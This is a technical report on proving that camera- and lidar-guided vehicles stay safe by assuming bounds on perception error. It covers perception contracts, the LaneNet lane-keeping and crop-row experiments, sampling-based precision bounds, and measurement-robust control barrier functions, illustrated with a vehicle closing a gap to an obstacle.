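# Closed-loop verification under assumed bounds on perception error

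## The control loop, the perception error and the two-part safety claim

Closed-loop verification under assumed bounds on perception error is a method for proving that a robot or vehicle stays safe when it steers by camera or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Engineers assume that the machine's estimates, such as its position or its distance to an obstacle, are never wrong by more than a stated amount. They then prove that no error within that amount can lead to a collision or a lane departure. The loop is "closed" because the machine's movements change what its sensors record next, so the proof has to cover the whole cycle of sensing and acting, not just the vision software.

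The method is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system against a precisely written requirement. The usual alternatives are simulation and road or flight tests. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that these methods work on full-scale systems but give no guarantee about untested situations. Their survey covers verification work on lane keeping, aircraft taxiing, automated landing and formation flight, most of it in simulation.

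### The loop

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a lane-keeping car as four functions connected in a loop. The state x goes around this loop. It consists of the physical quantities that the safety claim is about, which for this car are the position of the front axle and the heading.

The first function is the sensor. It produces an image from the state and from the environment parameters c, which are conditions such as lighting, road surface and the style of the lane markings. These conditions change the picture without being part of the state. The second function is the learned estimator, a neural network with some geometric processing around it. In this case a network called LaneNet takes a colour image of 512 by 256 pixels and picks out the pixels that belong to lane markings. Further steps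 fit curves through them and convert the result to a view from above. Out come two numbers, the car's distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The controller turns those two numbers into a steering angle, and the dynamics, here a standard model of how a car with a given steering angle moves, give the state one time step later. In one line:

x(t+1) = dynamics( x(t), controller( estimator( sensor( x(t), c ) ) ) )

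Some of the four parts are much better understood than others. The dynamics and the steering rule for this car fit in a few lines of trigonometry. The estimator is a definite program, but it is too large for most verification tools. The sensor has no usable formula. Engineers may not know every environment parameter that matters, and they do not know exactly how each one alters the image, so Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about this function. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated landing, makes the same division. It treats the dynamics and controller as available for analysis, and the environment and everything from camera to estimate as a black box that one can only sample. This report calls that black box the perception map, meaning the whole path from state and environment parameters to the estimate.

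### Why nobody can write down which images belong to which state

A direct proof about the perception map would need a formal statement of which images can occur in each state. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) explains the difficulty using pedestrians. A certifier would like to prove that the car detects every pedestrian in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. Stating this formally requires describing the set of all images that contain pedestrians, but there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like. Few grids of pixel values are pictures of anything, and no rule separates those that are. A rule that could find the number and positions of pedestrians in any image without mistakes would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to verify the neural network.

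The root problem is that a pixel has no meaning by itself, so a safety requirement about pedestrians does not translate directly into inequalities on pixels. Size makes this problem worse. Girard-Satabin and colleagues contrast the pedestrian case with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have proved safety properties of a neural network that implements ACAS Xu. The network's inputs are quantities such as the position of an intruding aircraft, so a requirement like "if the intruder is close and ahead, turn" translates directly into inequalities on them.

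The requirement on the whole vehicle is much easier to state. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) proposed specifying the behaviour of the complete system instead of the learned component. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is a precise requirement on physical quantities, with no reference to images or neural networks. The remaining problem is to connect this requirement to a controller that acts on images.

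One way is to include a mathematical model of the camera in the proof. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a small image generator for this purpose and note that the guarantee applies to the real system only to the extent that the generator is faithful. The other is to leave images out of the proof.

### Perception as the true value plus an error

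Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, took the second way. They treat camera and neural network together as a "virtual sensor", which returns the quantity of interest plus an error:

estimate = true value + e

This equation holds for any perception system, however inaccurate, because the perception error e is defined as the estimate minus the true value. The next step is to choose a set E, called the error bound, and assume that e always lies in it. A simple bound might be that the estimated distance is never off by more than half a metre.

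With this substitution, rain, glare, worn paint and the network's quirks can affect the vehicle only through e, which is one or two numbers, whereas the image has several hundred thousand. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses the same substitution because reasoning about safety then requires a bound on the error term instead of a model of the perception map.

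Closed-loop verification can represent perception error as a set of possible errors instead of the bell curve that engineers commonly use for sensor noise. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) describes the errors of learned perception as "wildly biased" and dependent on the state, so they do not scatter evenly around zero or average out. Geng and colleagues give examples: images blur at high speed, and laser pulses reflect away from the sensor when it is at certain angles to a surface. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) shows larger errors in rain and fog in simulated cruise-control scenes, and in one scene the system fails to detect the car ahead. A set requires no assumption about how often each error occurs or whether errors cancel. It can also vary with the state, so that the bound is tight where perception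 is good and loose where it is poor.

Control theorists used such sets long before anyone applied them to neural networks. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in a paper on state estimation, credit Hans Witsenhausen with first treating measurement errors as unknown quantities confined to a given set, in the 1960s. In a second paper that year, *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, they asked how to keep a system inside a prescribed region when an adversary called "Nature" picks the worst disturbances and measurement errors those sets allow. For imperfect measurements, they computed an ellipsoid certain to contain the true state and steered its centre so that the whole ellipsoid stayed inside the region. This became part of robust output-feedback control, in which the controller receives measurements and not the state itself. Mayne, Allgöwer and colleagues (2006), in *Robust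 output feedback model predictive control of constrained linear systems*, treated the problem for controllers that re-plan a short stretch of the future at every step. Dean and colleagues brought learned perception into this framework in 2019, with what was to their knowledge the first guarantee of its kind for a vision-based control system. *VISION-SLS* (2026) still introduces perception in the loop as a case of output-feedback control. The older theory took the error set as given, but for a neural network somebody has to find it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) observes that a family of control methods assumes the bound without deriving it.

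### Two premises and a conclusion

With the error bound in place, the safety claim becomes a short argument.

Premise 1 (conformance) is that the perception error lies in the bound E for every state and every setting of the environment parameters in the operating domain.

Premise 2 (correctness): the controller keeps the system safe for every sequence of errors drawn from E.

Conclusion: the real system, with its real camera and its real neural network, is safe throughout the operating domain.

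The operating domain is the range of states and conditions that the engineers' claim covers, for example dry roads in daylight below a certain speed. Mitra and colleagues call the two parts "Conformance (A)" and "Correctness (B)". Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) split the problem the same way in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. Premise 2 concerns equations and program code, and existing verification tools can handle it. Premise 1, in their view, has no formal proof because it is about which images go with which states, so they support it by testing.

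Both premises use the same set E. A larger E is more likely to contain every real error, as premise 1 requires, but the controller must then tolerate more errors to satisfy premise 2. If the bound is zero, premise 2 is as easy to satisfy as possible, but premise 1 is false for any real camera.

Premise 2 also depends on a model of the physical world. The theorem of Astorga and colleagues requires the model to include every behavior the real environment can produce. In their example of skidding, the model can allow the car to slip by any amount up to some limit, without calculating how wet the road is. If the real car slips further than that, the proof no longer applies, however accurate the car's perception is.

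There are two common ways to establish premise 2. One is to find an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the system starts in an invariant that contains no unsafe state, it stays safe for as long as it runs. The other is to compute the reachable set, which is every state the system can be in at a given time under all permitted starts, disturbances and perception errors, and check that it contains no unsafe state. The exact reachable set is usually too hard to compute, so tools compute a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the exact one.

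The argument appears circular. The controller acts on the estimates, its actions determine which states the vehicle visits, and those states determine which errors occur. A bound measured while the car drove near the lane centre does not limit the errors at the lane's edge, and a large error near the centre may send the car there. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), on robot navigation, calls a statistical version of this problem "closed-loop distribution shift". If engineers use a robot's recorded errors to recalibrate its perception system, the robot then moves differently and visits different states, so the recorded errors no longer represent those it will make. The paper's remedy is to use the worst error over all states in an environment, whether or not the robot visits them.

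An invariant offers another solution, by induction. Suppose premise 1 holds everywhere in the invariant. If the vehicle is inside the invariant at some time step, the current error is within the bound. By premise 2, acting on an estimate with such an error keeps the vehicle inside the invariant at the next step, where premise 1 holds again. Since the vehicle starts inside, it never leaves. Miao and colleagues therefore require conformance only at states in the invariant. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) uses the same idea in designing the controller. Its error bound is valid only while the measured part of the state stays within a set range, and staying within that range is one of the constraints the controller must satisfy.

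Dean and colleagues' bound has the same dependence, since it is reliable only near states in the training data. Extending a bound from a sampled state to its neighbours requires a limit on how fast the error can change, and the standard limit is a Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L times d.

When premise 1 fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it. Miao and colleagues simulated 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original vision system had led to a safety violation. They then added a correction that computes the possible true states from each estimate and acts on the riskiest one. The correction restored safety in 33 of the scenarios. They suggest that in the other 12, the sets of possible states, learned from data, may not have been fully conformant.

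### A vehicle closing a gap

The smallest useful example has one number for its state. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle, x is the gap between them in metres, and u is the vehicle's speed in metres per second, so that

dx/dt = −u

The safety requirement is that x stays at 2 m or more. A camera supplies an estimate of the gap, and the controller sets the speed to

u = 0.5 × (estimate − 2)

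or to zero when this formula gives a negative number. The vehicle never reverses.

With perfect perception, the estimate equals x, and a vehicle that starts 10 m away sets off at 4 m/s and slows as it gets closer. The gap after t seconds is 2 + 8·exp(−0.5t) metres, which is 4.9 m after two seconds and 2.05 m after ten. It approaches 2 m but never reaches it. The set of gaps of 2 m or more is an invariant because the commanded speed is zero at exactly 2 m.

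If the camera overestimates the gap by a constant 0.5 m, the speed becomes 0.5 × (x + 0.5 − 2), or 0.5 × (x − 1.5), and the gap shrinks towards 1.5 m. Starting from 10 m, the vehicle crosses the 2 m line after about 5.7 seconds, still moving at 0.25 m/s. The controller has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so a 0.5 m error changes the speed by at most 0.25 m/s at any moment, but even this small change makes the vehicle violate the requirement. A constant underestimate of 0.5 m makes the vehicle settle 2.5 m from the obstacle, which is safe but further back than necessary.

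A bound on the average perception error cannot replace a bound on the largest error, because errors that average to zero can still shrink the gap step by step. Once the gap is below 2 m, an underestimate of it only makes the vehicle stand still, while a large enough overestimate moves the vehicle forward, and it cannot back up to undo the movement.

Reachable sets show the effect of the errors before any violation occurs. With starting gaps of 8 to 10 m and perfect perception, the gap after two seconds is between 4.2 and 4.9 m. If the error can take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 m at each moment, the range widens to 3.9 to 5.3 m. Both ranges are safe at that time, but the lower end of the second keeps falling towards 1.5 m.

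Premise 2 is therefore false for this controller when the error bound is half a metre either way, and no amount of evidence for premise 1 will make the vehicle safe. The engineer can demand better perception by working backwards from the 2 m requirement to a perception contract, which lists the acceptable estimates at each true gap. Or the engineer can keep the camera and change the controller, for instance by using a measurement-robust control barrier function, which restricts the vehicle to speeds that are safe for every true gap compatible with the estimate.

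## Deriving tolerable perception errors from a safety requirement

To work backwards from a safety requirement, an engineer asks which estimates, at each true state, would still lead to a safe action. For the vehicle closing a gap, the answer takes two lines of algebra. Suppose the controller reads the camera once a second and holds the commanded speed until the next reading, so that

next gap = x − u, with u = 0.5 × (estimate − 2)

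and u is zero when the formula gives a negative number. The invariant is again the set of gaps of 2 m or more. The next gap stays in this set exactly when 0.5 × (estimate − 2) is at most x − 2, which rearranges to

estimate ≤ 2x − 2, or e ≤ x − 2

The tolerable overestimate is therefore x − 2 metres. At a true gap of 6 m, it is 4 m. A camera that reports 10 m makes the vehicle drive at 4 m/s, and one second later the vehicle is exactly 2 m from the obstacle. At 3 m the tolerable overestimate is 1 m, and at 2 m it is zero. Underestimates of any size are tolerable, because they only make the vehicle slow down or stop.

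A camera that always overestimates by 0.5 m stays within this limit only at gaps of 2.5 m or more. If the vehicle starts 10 m away, the gap falls to 5.75, 3.63, 2.56 and 2.03 m over the first four seconds. At 2.03 m the controller can tolerate an overestimate of at most 3 cm, and a second later the vehicle is 1.77 m from the obstacle.

A single bound for all states would have to be as tight as the limit at the worst state, which here is zero. A limit that varies with the state permits large errors where they do no harm. Mitra and colleagues write that, in real systems, uniform bounds work where conditions hardly change but become too restrictive as the environment varies more.

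Even the varying limit is zero at 2 m, which no camera can meet, so the controller needs a margin. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 below the speed limit never speeds. Similarly, if the vehicle aims to stop at 2.5 m, with u = 0.5 × (estimate − 2.5), the tolerable overestimate becomes x − 1.5, which is half a metre at the 2 m line. However, a vehicle with an accurate camera then stops half a metre earlier than necessary.

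The limit also depends on how long the vehicle acts on one reading. With ten readings a second, the original controller could tolerate an overestimate of 76 m at a gap of 6 m, because even at the resulting 40 m/s the vehicle would travel only 4 m between readings. At a gap of 2 m, the limit would still be zero.

### The contract and the theorem

Astorga and colleagues call a relation of this kind a perception contract. Their definition uses the idea of a configuration, which is everything that determines what the system does next: the true values p that perception is supposed to estimate, the other variables of the environment model (such as speed), the current command, and the controller's memory. An estimate q preserves the invariant at a configuration if the controller's response to q leaves the system inside the invariant. A relation C between true values and estimates is a perception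 contract if

for every configuration in the invariant with true value p, and every estimate q: if C(p, q) holds, then q preserves the invariant at that configuration.

In the gap example, C(x, q) is the inequality q ≤ 2x − 2.

This condition is strong because it covers every configuration, and many configurations share the same p. Astorga and colleagues show a simulated car in the rightmost of three lanes, heading towards the middle lane. The neural network detects only two lanes, so the controller keeps its heading when it should steer right. This mistake preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed. The contract rejects the estimate at any speed, even though a test driver going slowly would notice nothing wrong.

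The definition does not refer to a camera or a neural network. Whether the real perception map obeys the contract is a separate question, called conformance, although Miao and colleagues include conformance in their definition of a contract. Mitra and colleagues explain that tools for verifying neural networks cannot check conformance, because a contract relates the network's output to the true value behind the image, which the network never receives, rather than to the network's input. A vehicle also lacks the true value while driving, so it cannot evaluate the contract then. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore learn the reverse relation, from an estimate to the true values it may stand for.

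The main theorem of Astorga and colleagues has three assumptions:

1. With perfect perception, the controller and the environment model together satisfy an invariant that contains only safe configurations.
2. The environment model simulates the real environment.
3. C is a perception contract for that invariant, and the real sensor and network obey it in every configuration that the real system can reach.

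The conclusion is that the real system is safe. The environment here includes the vehicle's own motion as well as the road.

"Simulates" in the second assumption means that states of the real environment can be matched with states of the model in a way that meets three conditions. Matched states must have the same true values p. Every real starting state must match one of the model's starting states. Whenever the real environment can move from one state to another, the model must have a move from the matching state to a state that matches the new one. Matched states may differ in their other variables, so the skidding model can leave out the wetness of the road.

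The proof extends the step-by-step induction on the invariant to show that the real state always has a matching model state inside the invariant. At each step, the contract permits the network's estimate for the current p. The matching model state has the same p, so the controller's response to that estimate keeps the model inside the invariant. When the real environment then moves, the model has a matching move, and the new model state is also in the invariant. The safety requirement refers only to p and the controller's memory, which are the same in the real state and the matching model state, so the real state is safe.

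The second assumption can fail in the gap example, where the modelled vehicle travels exactly u metres in a second. If a real vehicle travels 10% further, a permitted estimate of 10 m at a true gap of 6 m leaves a gap of only 1.6 m. The engineer can allow for this by letting the modelled vehicle travel any distance up to 1.1u, but this more cautious model reduces the tolerable overestimate at 6 m from 4 m to about 3.3 m.

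For any invariant there is a largest contract, which contains every pair (p, q) that preserves the invariant in all configurations. In the gap example, its boundary is a straight line. For a car, the boundary involves the trigonometry of the steering rule and the vehicle's motion, and Astorga and colleagues warn that a simple logic may be unable to express it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the equivalent for a discrete model of the system, which is the weakest assumption about perception under which the requirement still holds. This assumption does not depend on any particular network. The lane-keeping and crop-row studies instead look for a smaller, simpler contract that still contains the estimates one particular network produces.

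### Fitting a centre and a safe radius

Hsieh and colleagues build their contract by dividing the states into cells and giving each cell a ball of permitted estimates. They get the centre of each ball from data and derive its radius from the safety requirement.

The first step for each cell is to run the network on images with known true values p. Linear regression then finds a matrix A and a vector b such that A·p + b is close to the network's estimates. This accounts for systematic bias. If the network reports the car too far left in some cell, the ball centered at A·p + b also shifts left.

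The second step looks for the nearest dangerous estimate. An optimisation solver, Gurobi, computes

r* = the minimum of ‖q − (A·p + b)‖

over all states in the cell and all estimates q that would make the controller steer the car out of the invariant. The radius r is slightly smaller than r*, because the solver reports how far its answer may be from the true minimum and the algorithm subtracts that amount. If no estimate is dangerous anywhere in the cell, the radius is infinite.

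The ball therefore satisfies the correctness premise by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also translated the finished contract into C and used the program verifier CBMC to check it together with the controller's code. This check covers differences between formulas and software, such as a division by zero that the programmer has to avoid when computing an angle.

The procedure does not guarantee that the network's estimates stay inside the ball. A true abstraction of perception would contain every estimate the perception map can produce, so the researchers call theirs an "approximate abstraction of perception". The first version of the work, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), states that replacing the network with an abstraction shifts the problem to proving that the abstraction covers the network, but it does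 not attempt that proof. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) describes the result as a compromise, in which the abstraction provably preserves the invariant and its coverage of the real component is estimated by sampling.

The measure of coverage is precision, the share of the network's estimates on test images that fall inside the ball.

The main experiment used the lane-keeping car with LaneNet in a simulator. The car drove at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. The cells covered positions up to 1.2 m from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane direction, and the researchers compared grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. The invariant required that the tracking error never increase from one step to the next, where

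V = √(d² + ψ²)

combines the distance d from the lane centre, in metres, with the heading error ψ, in radians.

Computing a contract took about 7 seconds per cell, or 271 seconds for the coarsest grid and 1,097 seconds for the finest. On the finest grid, precision exceeded 90% in several cells. Smaller cells improve precision because a straight line fits the network's behaviour better over a short range, and because the worst state in a large cell determines the radius for the whole cell. Precision also rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads, since the estimates then varied less. Precision was low in two corners of the grid, where the car is far from the centre and pointing away from it. Hsieh and colleagues regard these states as truly unsafe.

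They also ran the car with the contract in place of LaneNet, drawing a random permitted estimate at each step. Over 50 three-second runs, the tracking error was on average close to that of the car with LaneNet. This is evidence that the contract resembles LaneNet in typical driving, but it gives no information about the rare large errors that conformance has to exclude.

In the second experiment, a small farm robot drove between crop rows 0.76 m apart, using a different network (ResNet-18) and a different motion model. Leaving the row or turning more than 30 degrees counted as unsafe. The tests covered five kinds of field, from baby corn to late tobacco, and grids of 25, 100 and 400 cells. Finer grids again gave higher precision, and precision was again low in the dangerous corners.

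Both experiments used states of at most three dimensions. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of estimated quantities, so Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states by the size of V and by quadrant, with similar results. *Refining Perception Contracts* later applied contracts to flight control systems with 6 and 12 dimensions.

### Failure at the centre of the lane

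Surprisingly, the contracts' precision dropped to almost zero where the car is safest, in cells around the lane centre with the car pointing straight ahead.

The safe radius shrinks towards zero near the centre line because the invariant requires that the tracking error never grow. A car with almost no tracking error can meet this requirement only if its estimates are almost perfect. For example, if the car is 1 cm right of the centre line and the estimate puts it 1 cm left, the controller steers right and the tracking error grows. In some cells the regression centre was itself a dangerous estimate, so the permitted set was empty and precision was zero by definition.

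A simpler steering rule shows how much the tolerable error depends on the choice of invariant. Suppose the car removes a tenth of its estimated offset from the centre at every step. When the car is 1 cm off, an error of more than 1 cm towards the other side increases the offset and violates the strict invariant. If the invariant only requires the offset to stay below 1 m, the car tolerates an error of almost 10 m from the same position, because one step moves it by only a tenth of the estimated offset.

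Hsieh and colleagues made this kind of repair by replacing the non-increasing error with the fixed region V ≤ 1.27, which the car with perfect perception never leaves. A car in this region is at most 1.27 m from the lane centre, and the lane edge is at 2 m. The low-precision cells around the centre disappeared, but the dangerous corners remained.

Astorga and colleagues relaxed the invariant differently, to

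V(next) ≤ max( V(now), ρ )

Setting ρ = 0 gives the strict rule, while ρ = 1 lets the tracking error grow as long as it stays below 1. They divided the same range of positions and headings into 40 cells and called a cell safe if every estimate in their training data preserved the invariant there. With the same network and images, 22 cells were safe under the strict rule and 30 under the relaxed one.

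An invariant that is easy to prove with perfect perception can thus be useless with a camera, so engineers have to choose it with the expected errors in mind. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generalises contracts to proofs that a system converges to a target region. It too allows an aircraft some remaining error around its reference path.

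### What 300 images per cell establish

Precision is a measurement on a sample, and the true share of estimates inside the ball may be lower. Hsieh and colleagues bound the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. With N images in a cell, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true precision ≥ measured precision − √( ln(1/δ) / 2N )

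They used at least 300 images per cell and δ = 0.1, so the last term is at most √(2.303/600), or about 0.062. If 95% of the estimates from 300 images in a cell fall inside the ball, the true proportion is at least 88.8% with 90% confidence. Even if all 300 do, the guaranteed proportion is only 93.8%. Reducing the last term to 0.01 would take about 11,500 images per cell.

The 90% confidence applies to each cell separately, so in a grid of 160 cells the bound could fail in as many as 16 on average. For 90% confidence that the bound holds in all 160, the standard correction divides δ by 160, which raises the subtracted term from 0.062 to 0.111.

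Hsieh and colleagues warn that precision is not the probability that the car is safe. They drew their test images from a uniform distribution over states and conditions, but a real car spends most of its time in some states, rarely visits others, and may meet conditions that were never sampled. Converting precision into a probability of safety would require knowing how the test distribution relates to the one the car encounters.

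Precision can also overstate safety because it describes single estimates, while the controller in this study acted ten times a second. If each estimate had a 95% chance of lying inside the ball, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 estimates in five seconds did so would be about 8%. Yet the car could be much safer than that, so precision can also understate safety, because the ball stops at the nearest dangerous estimate and many estimates beyond it are harmless.

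The results for separate cells also have to be considered together, because high precision in the starting cell is not enough if the car can drift into a cell where precision is poor.

### Learning decision trees from counterexamples

A ball around the true value is a crude way to describe the permitted estimates because it must extend equally far on both sides. In the gap example, it excludes large underestimates even though any underestimate is acceptable. Astorga and colleagues therefore use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on sums and differences of the true and estimated values.

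Their procedure begins with pairs of a true value and the network's actual estimate of it. It labels a pair positive if Gurobi finds that the estimate preserves the invariant, and negative otherwise. A learning algorithm then builds a decision tree that classifies every labelled pair correctly. Gurobi searches for a pair that the tree permits but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the procedure adds it as a negative pair and builds a new tree. The loop ends when no counterexample remains. The final tree permits every harmless estimate in the training data and, at least in principle, no harmful estimate.

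"In principle" is needed because Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns spurious counterexamples that the tree already excludes. A second solver, Z3, identifies these. When Gurobi finds only spurious counterexamples, Astorga and colleagues accept the contract but acknowledge that they have not technically proved it safe. Correctness is supposed to be the part of the argument that can be proved, so this gap deserves more than a mention in the implementation details.

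One of the learned contracts applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of the centre and pointing back towards it at 0.10 to 0.16 radians. Write e₁ for the error in distance and e₂ for the error in heading. The main branch of the tree permits an estimate if

e₁ + e₂ < 0.163 and e₂ < 0.132

A second branch allows somewhat larger sums under an extra condition. Neither error has a lower limit, because negative errors make the car steer harder towards the centre. The contract is therefore one-sided, like the one for the gap.

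The LaneNet study used 24,144 training pairs and the same 40 cells. With the relaxed invariant and a fixed speed of 2.8 m/s, trees that tested only the two errors succeeded in all 30 safe cells, taking 72 seconds per cell on average. Trees that could use all four true and estimated values succeeded in 26 of the 30. When the speed could be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 m/s, the four-value trees succeeded in all 30, but they took 321 seconds per cell and, in one case, 141 rounds of counterexamples. For the farm robot, with 7,733 pairs and 25 cells, the four-value trees succeeded in every cell, taking about 3 seconds in a safe cell and 18 minutes in an unsafe one.

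Astorga and colleagues also ran the 2022 method on the lane-keeping car, again at fixed speed and with the relaxed invariant. They used training images from one road and test images from three.

| | Centre and radius | Tree, two errors | Tree, four values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with a contract (of 40) | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Average time per cell | 5.3 s | 93.7 s | 97.6 s |
| Harmless training estimates included, safe cells | 94.7% | 100% | 99.98% |
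| Harmless training estimates included, unsafe cells | 50.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Test estimates sorted correctly, safe cells | 96.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Test estimates sorted correctly, unsafe cells | 56.8% | 96.4% | 96.6% |

The comparison favours the trees partly because their algorithm is designed to include every harmless training estimate, and the older method is not. But the trees also did better on roads outside the training data, which suggests that they did not just fit the training examples. The older method is nearly twenty times faster.

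For a harder test, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each and checked the estimates along the way. They also report "precision", but define it as the share of pairs that the contract correctly classifies as harmless or harmful. With the relaxed invariant and a fixed speed, precision was 99.9% in safe cells. In unsafe cells, it was 80% for trees that tested the two errors and 89% for trees that tested all four values. In 400 drives of the farm robot, precision was 100% in safe cells and 83% or 99% in unsafe ones.

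These figures show that the contracts describe harmless errors well, but not that the perception system always conforms to them. The theorem requires every estimate to lie inside the contract, so the proof no longer applies if one falls outside, even if the error is harmless. The simulated car took 20 readings a second, so if one in a thousand fell outside the contract, this would happen about every 50 seconds.

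In the unsafe cells, a high score means that the contract correctly rejects many estimates that LaneNet produces. Astorga and colleagues state that the car with its current network is evidently not safe. When the car is at the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, the network often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. Conformance is false in those cells, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a car that can reach them. The contract still specifies the largest error that a better network may make there with this controller, which gives the engineer a precise target.

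## Controllers that stay safe under a known error bound

When a camera cannot meet its contract, the engineer can change the controller instead. Control barrier functions are a general way to compute the margin the controller needs, such as the extra half metre for the gap vehicle. They also work for machines like a self-balancing Segway, where the right margin is much less obvious.

### Barrier functions and safety filters

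A control barrier function h gives every state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is not. For the gap, h(x) = x − 2. The system stays safe as long as h never falls below zero, so the controller limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The engineer chooses α, an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall quickly far inside the safe set, but it must not fall at the boundary, where h is zero. A function h is a control barrier function only if every safe state has some input that satisfies the condition.

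The gap vehicle has dh/dt = −u. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 × (x − 2), so its original controller always drives at the highest speed the condition allows.

The theory covers systems in which the input u enters the equations of motion linearly:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

The rate of change of h then also has two parts:

dh/dt = F(x) + G(x)·u

The drift F is how fast h changes when the input is zero, and the gain G is how much each unit of input adds to that rate. Researchers write them as L_f h and L_g h. The gap vehicle has F = 0 and G = −1.

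Engineers often add the condition to an existing controller as a safety filter. The existing controller proposes an input, and the filter applies the input closest to it that satisfies

F(x) + G(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

If the proposed input already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it. Otherwise, the filter finds the closest permitted input by solving a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under a linear constraint. In an experiment in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a Segway-type robot stayed within 15 degrees of upright only when such a filter was active.

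### Tightening the condition for perception error

The filter needs the true state x. If it has only an estimate x̂, it checks the condition at the wrong state and may allow an unsafe input. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tightens the condition so that it holds at every true state compatible with the estimate.

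Suppose the true state is never further than ε from the estimate. Each of the three terms in the condition can then differ between x̂ and x by at most its Lipschitz constant times ε:

- the drift F by at most L_F·ε
- the term α(h) by at most L_α·ε
- the term G·u by at most L_G·ε·‖u‖, where ‖u‖ is the size of the input

Subtracting all three from the value at the estimate gives the lowest value that the condition could have at the true state. The filter requires this value to be at least zero:

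F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) − ε·(L_F + L_α) − ε·L_G·‖u‖ ≥ 0

This is the condition for a measurement-robust control barrier function, or MR-CBF. The bound ε may vary with the measurement. If ε is zero, the condition reduces to the original one.

The last term penalises large inputs. If the filter does not know exactly how an input affects safety at the true state, a larger input also has a larger uncertain effect. The gap vehicle has no such penalty, because its gain is −1 everywhere and L_G is therefore zero. L_F is also zero, and L_α is 0.5. With a bound of 0.5 m, the condition is

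−u + 0.5 × (estimate − 2) − 0.5 × 0.5 ≥ 0

and the highest permitted speed is

u = 0.5 × (estimate − 2.5)

This is the earlier rule with the half-metre margin. If the controller constantly overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, the vehicle approaches the 2 m line without crossing it. If it constantly underestimates by 0.5 m, the vehicle settles at 3 m. Errors that vary within the bound leave the vehicle between these two distances.

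The input penalty also changes the type of optimisation problem. The constraint is no longer linear in u, but it still has a convenient form:

ε·L_G·‖u‖ ≤ a linear function of u

The second-order cone is the set of pairs of a number and a vector in which the number is at least the vector's length. A second-order cone program minimises a linear function under constraints of this form. The squared distance in the filter's objective can also be written this way by adding one variable and one cone constraint. These problems are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

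### The largest error a barrier can tolerate

With a large enough error, the tightened condition may have no solution. Dean and colleagues' third theorem gives a limit on the error at each true state x, below which a solution always exists:

ε(x) < the larger of ‖G(x)‖ / (2·L_G) and (F(x) + α(h(x))) / (2·(L_F + L_α))

The two expressions correspond to two ways of staying safe. If the gain is large compared with its uncertainty, the filter can determine which direction of input improves safety, and a large enough input in that direction satisfies the condition. Otherwise, the system has to be safe enough with no input.

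The factor of 2 appears because the limit refers to the true state, while the filter works from the estimate. The estimate can be up to ε away from the true state, and the filter must allow for every state within ε of the estimate, so it may have to allow for states 2ε away from the true state. A limit in terms of the estimate would not need the factor, but it would be harder to use, since engineers usually test perception at known true states. Dean and colleagues also turn the limit into a rule for how densely training images must cover each region.

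A one-dimensional system shows how errors can make safe control impossible. It comes from Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026), in *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*. An object must stay between −1 and 1, but it drifts away from the centre, and faster the further out it is:

dx/dt = x + u, with h(x) = 1 − x² and α(h) = h

The condition at the true position is 1 − 3x² − 2xu ≥ 0. If the estimate is 0 and the error can be as large as 0.6, the object may be at 0.6, where the input must be −0.07 or lower, or at −0.6, where it must be 0.07 or higher. No input satisfies both. The filter would have to push the object back to the centre, but the estimate does not determine which side the object is on.

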